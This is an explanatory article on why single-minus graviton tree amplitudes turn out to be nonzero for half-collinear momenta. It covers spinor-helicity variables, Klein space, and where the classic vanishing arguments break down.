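# Why single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero

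## Graviton scattering, helicity and the spinor description of momenta

Physicists long thought that the tree amplitude for one negative-helicity graviton and three or more positive-helicity gravitons was zero, which would mean that to leading order no such process occurs. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed that the amplitude is nonzero when the momenta are "half-collinear". Real momenta in ordinary spacetime can meet this condition only if all the particles move along one line, but complex momenta, or momenta in a spacetime with two time directions, can meet it in many other ways.

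### Amplitudes, trees and gravitons

A scattering amplitude is a complex number assigned to a process with given incoming and outgoing particles, momenta and spins. Its squared magnitude gives the probability of the process. Physicists usually compute amplitudes with Feynman diagrams, in which lines represent particles and vertices represent elementary interactions. Each diagram translates into an algebraic expression, and the amplitude is the sum of these expressions over all diagrams whose external lines match the incoming and outgoing particles. An internal line carrying momentum p contributes a factor proportional to 1/p², called the propagator.

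Tree diagrams have no closed loops, so momentum conservation at each vertex fixes the momentum on every internal line. Each closed loop leaves one momentum to integrate over and adds powers of the coupling constant. The sum of the tree diagrams is therefore the leading contribution, and an amplitude that vanishes "at tree level" may still have smaller contributions from loops.

The number of tree diagrams grows rapidly with the number of particles. For two gluons (the carriers of the strong force) turning into several, *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes, Chapter 1* (Brandhuber, Plefka and Travaglini, 2022) gives 4 diagrams for two outgoing gluons, 220 for four and 10,525,900 for eight. Yet for one family of spin configurations, the diagrams sum to a single fraction, the Parke–Taylor formula, for any number of gluons. Much of the research on scattering amplitudes aims to explain why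 so many diagrams give such a simple result.

A graviton is a quantum of the gravitational field. To describe gravitons, we write the metric of spacetime as a flat background plus a small ripple, g = η + κh, where κ² = 32πG and G is Newton's constant. Quantizing h gives gravitons, which are massless and have spin 2. They have spin 2 because gravity couples to the energy-momentum tensor, a symmetric tensor with two indices, so the field that carries gravity must also be a symmetric two-index tensor, as *Quantum-Corrected and Hairy Black Holes via Analogue Gravity* (2026) explains. Since gravitational energy also gravitates, the field must couple to itself. Working out this self-coupling order by order leads back to general relativity. The self-coupling is also why gravitons scatter off one another.

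Nobody has a complete quantum theory of gravity, but Donoghue (2012) argues in *The effective field theory treatment of quantum gravity* that one can compute with gravitons at low energies without it. He calls the common claim that general relativity and quantum mechanics are incompatible "completely outdated". At low energies, unknown heavy physics acts over such short distances that it looks like a point interaction, and it only changes the values of a few constants. Massless particles travel far, and the low-energy theory treats them in full. Corrections come in powers of GE², where E is the collision energy. They are tiny until E approaches the Planck energy, where the expansion breaks down.

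His simplest example is the scattering of two gravitons. The tree amplitude is (i/4)κ²s³/(tu), where s, t and u are the squares of the three pairwise sums of momenta, and the first loop correction contains no adjustable parameter. Any complete theory that reduces to general relativity at low energy has to reproduce both. The effects are still beyond the reach of experiment, because the leading quantum correction to Newton's potential is about one part in 10⁴⁰ at a distance of one fermi, roughly the size of a proton. Physics at the Planck scale also remains as obscure as before. But *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) points out that a theory can describe the world correctly within a limited domain without being fundamental. Tree amplitudes are the safest part of that domain, because physicists generally regard them as equivalent to the classical field equations, as Guevara,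 Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, the predecessor of the graviton paper.

### Sorting amplitudes by helicity

Helicity is the component of a particle's spin along its direction of motion. An observer who overtakes a massive particle sees its direction of motion reversed, so its helicity changes sign. Nobody can overtake a massless particle, so all observers agree on its helicity. A graviton's helicity is either +2 or −2, or "plus" and "minus" for short.

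By convention all particles count as outgoing. An incoming graviton of helicity +2 enters the formulas as an outgoing one with reversed momentum and helicity −2. With that bookkeeping one can sort amplitudes by the number of minus legs:

- all-plus amplitudes have none;
- single-minus amplitudes have one;
- MHV amplitudes have two (the letters stand for "maximally helicity violating").

Reflection in a mirror exchanges plus and minus throughout, so each class has a twin with the signs swapped.

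In Donoghue's four-graviton results, only the amplitude in which both gravitons keep their helicity has a tree-level part. With all legs treated as outgoing, it has two plus and two minus legs, which makes it MHV. If both helicities flip, all four legs have the same sign; if one flips, one leg differs from the other three. Those two amplitudes begin at order κ⁴, with one loop. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026) extends the pattern to any number of particles, listing all-plus trees as zero, single-minus trees as zero except with three particles, and MHV as the first nonzero class. A footnote corrects the single-minus entry, citing the new results. The word "maximally" in MHV needs the same correction, because it assumes that a nonzero tree amplitude must have at least two minus legs.

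### Momenta as products of spinors

The square of a four-momentum is p² = p₀² − p₁² − p₂² − p₃², and for a massless particle it is zero. Now arrange the four components in a two-by-two matrix, with p₀ + p₃ and p₁ − ip₂ in the top row and p₁ + ip₂ and p₀ − p₃ in the bottom row. Its determinant is exactly p². A massless momentum thus gives a matrix with determinant zero, and such a matrix is always a column times a row:

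p = λλ̃.

The two-component objects λ and λ̃ are spinors. A momentum written in terms of them automatically satisfies p² = 0.

The splitting is not unique. Multiply λ by a number t and divide λ̃ by t, and p stays the same. Guevara and colleagues use this freedom to set the first component of λ to one:

λ = (1, z),  λ̃ = ω(1, z̃).

Three numbers, ω, z and z̃, now describe the particle. The size of ω sets the scale of its energy, and the sign of ω is positive for an outgoing particle and negative for an ingoing one. The other two numbers, z and z̃, fix the direction. In ordinary spacetime, z is a coordinate on the sky (Zhu 2026, *Topics in Celestial holography*). A particle with z = 0 moves along the third axis, and one with |z| = 1 moves at right angles to it.

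From two particles i and j one can form two antisymmetric products that Lorentz transformations leave unchanged. The angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ uses the λ's and the square bracket [ij] uses the λ̃'s. In the frame above they are

⟨ij⟩ = z_i − z_j,  [ij] = ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j).

Their product has a direct meaning. The matrix for p_i + p_j has ω_i + ω_j and ω_i z̃_i + ω_j z̃_j in its top row, and ω_i z_i + ω_j z_j and ω_i z_i z̃_i + ω_j z_j z̃_j in its bottom row. In the determinant the terms with ω_i² and ω_j² cancel, which leaves ω_i ω_j (z_i z̃_i + z_j z̃_j − z_i z̃_j − z_j z̃_i). That expression factorizes, and so

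(p_i + p_j)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij].

Brandhuber and colleagues, like many others, define the square bracket with the opposite sign. Propagators have squares such as (p_i + p_j)² in their denominators. In spinor language this square is a product of two factors, and whether they can vanish separately depends on the kind of spacetime.

### Minkowski space and Klein space

In Minkowski space, the ordinary flat spacetime with one time direction, they cannot. If the components of p are real, the two off-diagonal entries of the matrix are complex conjugates of each other. This forces λ̃ to be the conjugate of λ up to a sign, Brandhuber and colleagues note, and that sign is the sign of the energy. In the frame used here z̃ is simply the conjugate of z, so

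(p_i + p_j)² = ω_i ω_j |z_i − z_j|².

When ⟨ij⟩ vanishes, [ij] vanishes with it, and the two momenta are parallel.

One way to make the brackets independent is to let the momenta be complex. Then λ and λ̃ are unrelated. The other way is to keep the momenta real and change the spacetime. Dropping the i in front of p₂ in the matrix makes all four entries real and changes the determinant to p₀² + p₂² − p₁² − p₃². This is the square of a momentum in a flat space with two time and two space directions. Atanasov, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *(2,2) Scattering and the Celestial Torus*, call this space Klein space, after the mathematician Felix Klein. In Klein space, z and z̃ are independent real numbers.

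If one particle has ω₁ = 1, z₁ = 0, z̃₁ = 0 and another has ω₂ = 2, z₂ = 0, z̃₂ = 3, then ⟨12⟩ = 0 but [12] = −6. The two momenta point in different directions, yet (p₁ + p₂)² = 0. When every pair of particles in a process has ⟨ij⟩ = 0, the momenta are called half-collinear.

Physicists work in Klein space because the algebra is easier and, for most purposes, the results can be carried back to ordinary spacetime. An amplitude that is a rational function of the brackets is the same function in both spaces, and only the allowed values of the brackets differ. According to *Celestial Amplitudes as AdS-Witten Diagrams* (2022), anyone who varies λ and λ̃ independently is already working in Klein space. The older habit is to continue to Euclidean space, which has four space directions and no time. But as Atanasov and colleagues point out, no real particle can satisfy p² = 0 there, because a sum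 of four real squares vanishes only when every term does. In Klein space, particles can be on shell (that is, obey p² = 0), and the Lorentz group also splits into two independent factors, one acting on λ and the other on λ̃.

A drawback of Klein space is that it doesn't separate incoming from outgoing particles. In Minkowski space, particles arrive from one region at infinity, in the past, and leave to another, in the future. In Klein space, massless particles have a single connected region at infinity, with no "before" and "after". Atanasov and colleagues describe the resulting amplitude as one for a collection of particles to scatter into nothing, and expect that a suitable continuation can recover ordinary scattering from it. How to do this is less obvious for an amplitude that exists only on special momenta. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues write that they believe single-minus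 amplitudes exist for complex momenta too, but they leave the continuation as an open question.

### δ-functions and the iε prescription

The δ-function δ(x) is a spike that is zero everywhere except at x = 0 and has a fixed area. Most textbooks set the area to 1, but Guevara and colleagues set it to 2π to avoid many stray factors. With their convention, integrating f(x)δ(x) over x gives 2πf(0), so for f(x) = x² + 3 the answer is 6π. Replacing x with ax, where a is nonzero, divides the area by |a|, so δ(ax) = δ(x)/|a|.

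Every amplitude contains a δ-function for each component of total momentum, because the process happens only if momentum is conserved. Physicists usually strip these off and discuss the factor that multiplies them.

The second piece concerns the propagator, which blows up at p² = 0. Feynman's rule is to write 1/(p² + iε), with ε a small positive number that goes to zero at the end. To find the effect, split the fraction into real and imaginary parts:

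1/(x + iε) = x/(x² + ε²) − iε/(x² + ε²).

The real part tends to 1/x with a small symmetric gap cut out around zero, which mathematicians call the principal value, PV(1/x). The imaginary part is a bump of height 1/ε and width of order ε. Its area is π whatever the value of ε, so in the limit it becomes half of a δ-function with area 2π:

1/(x + iε) = PV(1/x) − (i/2)δ(x).

For example, in the integral from x = −1 to x = 2, the parts of the principal value from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 cancel, and the part from 1 to 2 gives ln 2. The spike adds −iπ.

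The iε has no effect away from x = 0, so a calculation with generic momenta can omit it. It matters for half-collinear momenta, where ⟨ij⟩ is zero but [ij] is not. In Klein space, ⟨ij⟩ can pass through zero while [ij] stays fixed at a nonzero value, which is impossible for real momenta in Minkowski space. The propagator 1/(⟨ij⟩[ij] + iε) then contains the term −(i/2)δ(⟨ij⟩)/|[ij]|, which is lost if the iε is omitted. The prescription is to some extent a choice in Klein space. The gluon and graviton papers both keep Feynman's, and the gluon paper mentions that others have been considered.

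### Three gravitons: an amplitude that real momenta never reach

The three-particle single-minus amplitude was already known to be nonzero for complex momenta. If three massless particles have momenta that sum to zero, then (p₁ + p₂)² = p₃² = 0, so ⟨12⟩[12] = 0, and the same holds for the other two pairs. For real momenta in Minkowski space, all six brackets vanish, leaving no nonzero brackets from which to build an amplitude. Physically, one massless particle cannot decay into two others unless all three are aligned, and *The four-dimensional on-shell three-point amplitude in spinor-helicity formalism and BCFW recursion relations* (2017) concludes that the amplitude must be zero. For complex momenta, the angle brackets can vanish while the square brackets remain nonzero. *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods* (2013) calls this a "loophole", a word Guevara and colleagues also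 use for a different one.

Symmetry then determines the answer almost completely. Suppose that the amplitude is a product [12]ᵃ[23]ᵇ[31]ᶜ. Rescaling the spinors of one particle leaves its momentum alone but must multiply the amplitude by a power fixed by that particle's helicity, which requires a + c = 2h₁, a + b = 2h₂ and b + c = 2h₃. For helicities +2, +2 and −2 the only solution is a = 6, b = c = −2. Miller gets the same expression from the Feynman rules, with its constant:

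M(1⁺, 2⁺, 3⁻) = −(iκ/2) [12]⁶ / ([13]² [23]²).

The argument works for massless particles of any spin. *Consistency Conditions on the S-Matrix of Massless Particles* (2007) stresses that it determines the full three-particle amplitude, including loop corrections, up to constant coefficients.

Putting the momentum-conserving δ-functions back in turns this into the form that Guevara and colleagues use. In the frame above, conservation means that the λ̃_i sum to zero and that the z_i λ̃_i sum to zero. Eliminate λ̃₃ from the second condition and it reads (z₁ − z₃)λ̃₁ + (z₂ − z₃)λ̃₂ = 0. If [12] is nonzero, λ̃₁ and λ̃₂ point in different directions, so both coefficients must vanish. By the two-dimensional version of the rescaling rule, the δ-functions for this condition equal δ(⟨13⟩)δ(⟨23⟩)/|[12]|. The first condition also makes [13] = −[12] and [23] = [12], and Miller's fraction reduces to [12]².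 Dividing by |[12]| leaves

M₁₂₃ = |[12]|,

apart from constants. This is the three-graviton amplitude in the graviton paper, and the absolute value, absent from Miller's formula, comes entirely from the δ-functions.

This single-minus tree amplitude is nonzero only where every angle bracket vanishes, and no experiment could probe it directly. *Scattering Amplitudes* (2013) says that three-particle amplitudes "do not occur in Nature", but physicists use them to build larger amplitudes. The standard method, BCFW recursion, shifts two of the external momenta by opposite amounts proportional to a complex number w, chosen so that total momentum is conserved and every particle stays massless. The amplitude becomes a function of w, with poles where some internal line satisfies p² = 0. At each pole it splits into a product of two smaller amplitudes. If the function goes to zero at large w, as it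 does for gravitons with a suitable choice of shift, Cauchy's theorem on complex integrals gives the original amplitude at w = 0 from the poles alone. For four gravitons, the smaller amplitudes are all three-graviton amplitudes. Their momenta are complex at the poles, but the sum over the poles is the physical four-graviton amplitude for real momenta.

Complex momenta were used in gravity calculations before the recursion was developed. According to *On-Shell Methods in Perturbative QCD* (2007), Goroff and Sagnotti used complex three-graviton momenta, which no real graviton can have, when they calculated the two-loop divergence of pure gravity. Their calculation addressed the consistency of Einstein's theory.

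The three-graviton amplitude is only a partial precedent for larger single-minus amplitudes. With three particles, momentum conservation forces the special configuration, so there is no generic configuration in which the amplitude could vanish. Four or more gravitons do have generic configurations, in which all the brackets are nonzero, and BCFW recursion gives the correct amplitudes there with every larger single-minus tree set to zero.

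## Why single-minus tree amplitudes were taken to vanish

Single-minus tree amplitudes with four or more particles were assumed to vanish because several quite different arguments give that result. The oldest results are for four particles. In *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space* (2003), Witten credited Bryce DeWitt with the first such selection rules, for gluons and for gravitons. Later arguments covered any number of particles. Each of these is valid for generic momenta but has a step that requires nonzero angle brackets.

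### Counting momenta

The polarization of a gluon enters an amplitude as a four-vector ε. In spinor form, a plus leg a and a minus leg n have

ε_a⁺ ∝ λ_r λ̃_a / ⟨ra⟩,  ε_n⁻ ∝ λ_n λ̃_s / [sn].

Here λ_r and λ̃_s are reference spinors, which we can choose freely. Adding a multiple of λ_a to λ_r doesn't change the denominator, since ⟨aa⟩ = 0, and adds a multiple of the particle's momentum, λ_a λ̃_a, to the numerator. By gauge invariance, this shift doesn't change the amplitude. Benincasa, Boucher-Veronneau and Cachazo, in *Taming Tree Amplitudes In General Relativity*, write the polarization of a graviton as the product of two gluon polarization vectors, ε⁺ε⁺ or ε⁻ε⁻, so an amplitude with n gravitons contains 2n of these vectors.

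The amplitude is a number, so each of these vectors must be dotted with either another polarization vector or a momentum. The dot product of λ_a λ̃_b with λ_c λ̃_d is proportional to ⟨ac⟩[bd]. If all the plus legs share the same λ_r, the product of any two plus vectors contains ⟨rr⟩ and vanishes. The product of a plus vector with the minus vector contains ⟨rn⟩, which also vanishes if we choose λ_r = λ_n. The two vectors of a single graviton are identical and have zero square. With this choice, all 2n vectors are mutually orthogonal, so each must be dotted with a momentum.

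Momenta enter the numerator only through the vertices. Every term in Einstein's action has two derivatives, so each vertex contributes two momenta, however many lines meet there. A tree with n external legs has at most n − 2 vertices, reached when all are cubic. The numerator therefore has at most 2(n − 2) = 2n − 4 momenta, too few to pair with all 2n polarization vectors, so every term in every diagram contains a vanishing dot product between two polarization vectors. For five gravitons, there are ten polarization vectors and at most six momenta.

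The margin is smaller for gluons. A cubic gluon vertex contributes one momentum and a quartic vertex none, so there are at most n − 2 momenta for n polarization vectors. Guevara and colleagues give this argument in the gluon paper and extend it to gravity in the graviton paper.

The same count shows why amplitudes with two minus legs can be nonzero. If k pairs of polarization vectors contract with each other, the other 2n − 2k vectors must contract with momenta, and there are enough momenta only if k is at least 2. Suppose legs i and j are minus, and choose λ_r = λ_i. The vectors of leg i are then orthogonal to all the others, but the two vectors of leg j can each contract with a vector from a plus leg. This gives k = 2, the minimum.

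The weak premise is that we can choose λ_r = λ_n. This choice turns the denominators of the plus polarizations into ⟨na⟩, so it is allowed only if ⟨na⟩ is nonzero for every plus leg a, which is true for generic momenta but not for half-collinear ones. With three particles, momentum conservation forces ⟨31⟩ = ⟨32⟩ = 0 when the square brackets are nonzero, so the choice is never available and the count does not show that the amplitude vanishes. This problem does not arise for the all-plus amplitude, because there is no minus leg and we can always find a common λ_r that isn't proportional to any of the λ's, even when they are all proportional to each other.

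### Supersymmetry

Supersymmetry pairs each particle with a partner whose spin differs by one half. The graviton's partner is the gravitino, which has spin 3/2, and a theory that contains both is called a supergravity. Supersymmetry also constrains pure general relativity, even though that theory has no gravitinos.

Supersymmetry results apply to pure-graviton trees because these trees have the same value in pure gravity as in supergravity. Gravitinos are fermions and enter each vertex in pairs, so a gravitino line must either run out to an external leg or close into a loop. A tree whose external legs are all gravitons allows neither, so it contains no gravitinos. *Two-Loop n-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity* (2026) relies on this equality to carry the supersymmetry results over. For the strong force, *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently* describes tree-level QCD as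 "effectively" supersymmetric in the same sense, with the lack of supersymmetry entering only through loops.

In 1977 Grisaru and Pendleton used supersymmetry to derive relations between amplitudes, now known as supersymmetric Ward identities. Graviton scattering was among their earliest applications, according to *Supersymmetric Ward Identities and NMHV Amplitudes involving Gluinos*. The derivation uses the supercharge Q, the operator that turns particles into their superpartners. Because Q gives zero when it acts on the vacuum, the amplitudes produced by letting Q act on each particle in a sequence in turn must add up to zero.

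To get the single-minus amplitude, start with a plus gravitino on leg 1, plus gravitons on legs 2 to n − 1, and a minus graviton on leg n. Q depends on a spinor λ_q that we are free to choose. Acting on leg 1, it produces a plus graviton and a factor ⟨q1⟩. Acting on leg n, it produces a minus gravitino and a factor ⟨qn⟩. Its action on the remaining legs gives factors with square brackets instead. As *On the Relationship between Yang-Mills Theory and Gravity* explains, the two sorts of terms come with independent anticommuting parameters, so each sort has to add up to zero by itself. The angle-bracket terms give, up to a sign between them,

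⟨q1⟩ M(all gravitons, leg n minus) ± ⟨qn⟩ M(gravitinos on legs 1 and n) = 0.

Now choose λ_q = λ_n. The second term drops out and leaves

⟨n1⟩ M(1⁺, …, (n−1)⁺, n⁻) = 0.

Dividing by ⟨n1⟩ gives M = 0, but this requires ⟨n1⟩ to be nonzero, as it is for generic momenta. If ⟨n1⟩ = 0, the identity holds for any M. Starting with the gravitino on any other plus leg gives the same result, so ⟨na⟩M = 0 for every a. The identities therefore require M to vanish unless all the λ's are proportional to λ_n, which is the half-collinear condition. So supersymmetry doesn't rule out the amplitude that Guevara and colleagues found, and *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues, 2026) has since incorporated it into supergravity.

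Ward identities for amplitudes with two minus legs also have angle brackets in their denominators. *Unexpected Cancellations in Gravity Theories* (2007) uses one of these identities to replace a pair of gravitons with particles of lower spin. Dividing by the brackets causes no trouble in practice in this case, because the amplitude has a value at generic momenta and that is the value people want.

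### Currents with one leg off shell

Unlike the two previous arguments, Miller's sums the diagrams explicitly, which shows where the zero comes from. It uses Berends–Giele currents, which Berends and Giele introduced to prove the Parke–Taylor formula. The current J(1, …, n−1) is the sum of all tree diagrams with n − 1 on-shell plus gravitons and one further leg, whose momentum p_n need not satisfy p_n² = 0. This leg will become the minus graviton.

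Miller works in light-cone gauge, which removes the unphysical components of the metric and leaves one field for each helicity. In this gauge general relativity has infinitely many vertices, but all except one have at least two minus legs. Attaching any of those to a diagram adds at least one external minus leg, so a tree with a single external minus leg can contain only the remaining vertex, which joins two plus gravitons and one minus.

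With one cubic vertex the current is easy to build. The last vertex in a tree splits the plus gravitons into two sets, each with a current of its own, so one can construct every current from smaller ones. A single graviton contributes J(1) = 1/⟨r1⟩⁴, which is a polarization factor. For two gravitons, the vertex contributes −(κ/2)⟨r1⟩²[12]²⟨r2⟩² and the propagator contributes 1/(⟨12⟩[12]). One factor of [12] cancels, and

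J(1, 2) = −(κ/2) [12] / (⟨12⟩ ⟨r1⟩² ⟨r2⟩²).

For three gravitons there are three diagrams, and each has the propagator 1/(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)² on the off-shell leg. In the sum, this propagator cancels completely. What is left is (κ/2)² times

[12][23] / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩ ⟨r1⟩² ⟨r3⟩²)

plus two similar terms with the labels permuted. The pattern continues for any number of gravitons. Miller points out that the result is unusual, since in a typical theory a tree amplitude blows up whenever the momentum on an internal line goes on shell, however many particles contribute to that momentum. Here such poles occur in single diagrams but not in their sum, and apart from the reference spinor the only denominators left are angle brackets of pairs of particles.

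To get the amplitude from the current J, one multiplies by p_n² to remove the last leg's propagator, multiplies by the minus polarization factor, which is proportional to ⟨rn⟩⁴, and sets p_n² = 0. A term in J with a factor of 1/p_n² would survive, but J has no such term. The factors multiplying p_n² are therefore finite, and the amplitude vanishes.

With two plus gravitons the step fails in an instructive way. There p₃² = ⟨12⟩[12], and J(1, 2) has ⟨12⟩ in its denominator. The two factors cancel before anything goes to zero, leaving

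[12]² ⟨r3⟩⁴ / (⟨r1⟩² ⟨r2⟩²)

up to a constant. In the frame used earlier, with the reference spinor (0, 1), this is the [12]² of the three-graviton amplitude. So three particles escape because the only pair in the current is also the pair whose invariant mass vanishes.

For four or more gravitons, p_n² is a sum of products ⟨ij⟩[ij] and can vanish while every ⟨ij⟩ is nonzero. J is then finite and the argument holds. If every ⟨ij⟩ vanishes, J is infinite, and zero times infinity has no definite value without further work. Miller states this exception. He also derives the generic result more quickly by choosing λ_r = λ_n, so that ⟨rn⟩⁴ = 0. This is the same choice as in the counting argument, and it has the same restriction because the current then has powers of ⟨na⟩ in its denominator.

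### Points and lines in twistor space

In a 2003 paper, Witten approached the same zeros through geometry and came closest to the later result. He worked in Klein space and used a Fourier transform to replace λ̃ with a new variable μ. Each particle then corresponds to a point (λ, μ), defined up to overall scale, in Penrose's twistor space.

The gluon MHV amplitude, for example, depends only on the λ's, apart from its δ-function for momentum conservation. One can write that δ-function as the integral of exp(i x·Σp_i) over spacetime points x. The Fourier transform over each λ̃_i then produces a factor δ²(μ_i + xλ_i). For a given x, the equation μ + xλ = 0 describes a straight line in twistor space, and the same x appears for every particle. So the amplitude is nonzero only if all n points lie on one line.

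Witten conjectured that gluon amplitudes in general are nonzero only if the points lie on an algebraic curve of degree

d = q − 1 + l,

where q is the number of minus legs and l the number of loops. A line has degree one, which matches q = 2 and l = 0. With no minus legs, a tree would need a curve of degree −1. There is no such curve, so all-plus trees vanish. With one minus leg the degree is zero, and a curve of degree zero is a point.

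If all the particles sit at the same point, all their λ's are proportional, and p_i·p_j vanishes for every pair. Three massless particles always satisfy this condition, and Witten treated that case separately. For four or more, generic momenta violate it, and he presented this as a new perspective on why single-minus trees vanish. But the formula gives a curve of degree zero for single-minus trees, whereas it gives no curve at all for all-plus trees. Taken literally, it allows a single-minus amplitude as long as every ⟨ij⟩ is zero. Brandhuber and colleagues note that the collapse of the curve to a point corresponds precisely to the half-collinear condition.

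This was a hint rather than a derivation. Witten called his analysis tentative and tested the conjecture on examples. His analysis also concerned gluons; for gravity, he showed only that MHV trees are again supported on curves, and he knew of no string theory that would explain this. Still, the special momenta can be real in Klein space, and Guevara and colleagues cite his observation about the point in a footnote to the gluon paper.

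### One loop

The zeros apply to tree amplitudes. In pure gravity, the one-loop single-minus amplitude is nonzero even for ordinary momenta, so a process with one minus-helicity graviton occurs as a quantum correction.

The counting argument fails at one loop because a diagram with n external legs can have n cubic vertices, two more than a tree. These vertices can supply 2n momenta, some of which involve the loop momentum, and that is exactly enough for 2n polarization vectors. The supersymmetry argument fails for pure gravity because gravitinos can circulate in supergravity loops, so the two theories' amplitudes no longer agree. In a supersymmetric theory the Ward identities still hold, and single-minus amplitudes vanish at every order for generic momenta.

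One-loop single-minus amplitudes are also much simpler than most loop amplitudes. Loops usually produce logarithms and related functions, which have branch cuts. To find the jump across such a cut, one splits the loop into two trees by putting two internal lines on shell. Each of those lines is a minus leg in one tree and a plus leg in the other. With the external minus leg, the two trees have three minus legs between them, so one tree has at most one. Miller uses the vanishing of such trees to conclude that the one-loop amplitude has no branch cuts and is a ratio of expressions in the brackets.

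Even with this simplification, the graviton amplitudes took some effort to compute. Explicit formulas existed for four, five and six gravitons before *n-point amplitudes with a single negative-helicity graviton* (Alston, Dunbar and Perkins, 2015) gave a recursive expression for any number. The difficulty came from double poles, which arise for complex momenta when two plus gravitons b and c have ⟨bc⟩ = 0 while [bc] is nonzero. The usual factorization rules fix only the leading part of a double pole, so Alston and colleagues had to compute the next part separately. People who worked on loops were thus familiar with one pair of particles in this configuration. The paper nevertheless described the single-minus amplitude as vanishing at tree level, with no condition on the momenta.

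### How carefully the zero was stated

That wording was common. *Scattering Amplitudes, Wilson Loops and the String/Gauge Theory Correspondence* (2008), a review, states that all-plus and single-minus gluon amplitudes "vanish identically at tree level in any gauge theory". It proves this by setting the reference vector of the plus legs equal to the momentum of the minus leg, and does not mention that this choice can be singular. Witten more carefully limited the statement to amplitudes with n > 3 particles, but he did not restrict their momenta.

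Recent papers use the word "generic" more often, but not always where it is needed. *Two-Loop n-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity*, from November 2026, attaches "for generic kinematics" to its proofs that all-plus trees vanish. The proof by reference spinors, at least, does not need this qualifier, because a suitable choice of spinors always exists in the all-plus case.

The older statements had good reasons behind them. For real momenta in Minkowski space, angle brackets vanish only when particles are collinear, and collision calculations can ignore that case. For complex momenta, physicists usually drop the iε and treat a tree amplitude as a meromorphic function, which is smooth apart from poles. Brandhuber and colleagues stress that in this setting the old statement is literally true. A meromorphic function that is zero for generic momenta is zero everywhere, so physicists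 who treated amplitudes this way had no reason to check the half-collinear case separately.

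## The half-collinear condition on the momenta

A set of massless momenta is half-collinear if

⟨ij⟩ = 0 for every pair i, j,

with no condition on the square brackets. Guevara and colleagues call the set of all such momenta the half-collinear regime. Two spinors have a vanishing angle bracket exactly when they are proportional, so every λ_i is a multiple of one common spinor λ. In the frame λ_i = (1, z_i) the condition simply means that all the z_i are equal. The ω_i and z̃_i remain free.

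### Momenta as arrows in a plane

If all particles share the same λ, their momenta p_i = λλ̃_i differ only in λ̃_i, which has two real components in Klein space and is therefore a vector in a plane. Up to a sign, [ij] is the area of the parallelogram that λ̃_i and λ̃_j span. The sum of two momenta is p_i + p_j = λ(λ̃_i + λ̃_j), which is again a product of two spinors, so its square is zero. The same is true for the sum of any number of the momenta.

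If all the z_i are equal, the momentum-conservation condition Σz_iλ̃_i = 0 follows from Σλ̃_i = 0. The only remaining condition is then Σλ̃_i = 0, which means that the arrows λ̃_i form a closed polygon when laid end to end.

For example, take four gravitons with z_i = 0 and the arrows

λ̃₁ = (1, 0),  λ̃₂ = (1, 1),  λ̃₃ = (1, 3),  λ̃₄ = (−3, −4).

The four momenta add up to zero. The first three gravitons are outgoing and the fourth is ingoing, with ω₄ = −3 and z̃₄ = 4/3. *Celestial OPE in Self Dual Gravity* (2023) gives the ordinary four-momentum p as proportional to ω(1 + zz̃, z + z̃, z − z̃, 1 − zz̃). The second graviton then has momentum (1, 1, −1, 1) and the third (1, 3, −3, 1). The square brackets are [12] = −1, [13] = −3, [14] = 4, [23] = −2, [24] = 1 and [34] = −5. None of them is zero, so no two momenta are parallel, yet (p_i + p_j)² = 0 for every pair.

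Half-collinear momenta are rare among the momenta a process could have. The momenta of n massless particles have 3n parameters, and momentum conservation removes four. In the half-collinear regime they have 2n + 1 parameters (an ω and a z̃ for each particle and one common z), and conservation removes two. The regime therefore has n − 3 fewer dimensions than the full set of allowed momenta. For n = 3 the difference is zero, which is why three-graviton momenta with nonzero square brackets are automatically half-collinear.

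### Collinear, soft and two-particle limits

In the ordinary collinear case, the square brackets also vanish, so all the arrows lie along one line and the polygon has no area.

In a soft limit, a particle's energy ω_s goes to zero, so the arrow λ̃_s vanishes along with every [sj], whatever the value of z_s. The half-collinear condition does not restrict the energies, so one can take a soft limit inside the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues did so in the gluon paper to check their amplitudes against Weinberg's soft theorem.

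The half-collinear condition most closely resembles the holomorphic collinear limit, in which ⟨12⟩ goes to zero for a single pair of particles while [12] and the other brackets stay nonzero. Miller describes this limit of tree amplitudes when both particles have plus helicity. The propagator 1/(⟨12⟩[12]) diverges, so the only diagrams that matter are those in which particles 1 and 2 meet at a cubic vertex. The amplitude becomes a "splitting function" for that vertex times a smaller amplitude, in which one plus particle of momentum p₁ + p₂ replaces the pair. If we start from a single-minus amplitude with five or more gravitons, the smaller amplitude is also single-minus and its momenta are generic, so it vanishes, and one vanishing angle bracket is therefore not enough to make the original amplitude nonzero.

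### A null circle on the boundary of Klein space

The possible directions of a massless particle in Minkowski space form the celestial sphere. In Klein space, p² = 0 means that the two time components of p form a vector of the same length as the two space components. If we rescale that length to one, the time components give a point on one circle and the space components a point on another, so a direction is a pair of angles, or a point on a torus. Atanasov and colleagues showed that the region at infinity that massless particles reach is the product of this "celestial torus" and an interval.

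The half-collinear condition puts all the particles on one curve on the torus. *Conformal Correlators on the Lorentzian Torus* (Melton, Sharma and Strominger, 2023) uses half the sum and half the difference of the two angles as coordinates σ and σ̃, with z = tan σ and z̃ = tan σ̃. Distances on the torus follow from ds² = −4 dσ dσ̃, so a curve of constant σ has zero length, like the path of a light ray. If all the z_i are equal, all the particles lie on one such null line, which closes into a circle around the torus. The direction of a particle's arrow λ̃ gives its position on the circle, and reversing its momentum moves it to the opposite point.

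The condition does not depend on the frame, because Lorentz transformations that act on z move the whole circle to another null circle, and those that act on z̃ move the particles along their circle.

### Where the vanishing arguments break

The counting argument can no longer use λ_r = λ_n, because that choice would make every plus polarization vector infinite. We can still keep all the vectors finite by choosing a λ_r that is not proportional to λ. The plus vectors are then still orthogonal to each other, but no longer to the two vectors of the minus graviton. Each of those two can contract with a vector from a plus graviton, which makes two contracted pairs. That leaves just enough momenta for the remaining vectors, so the count no longer rules out the amplitude.

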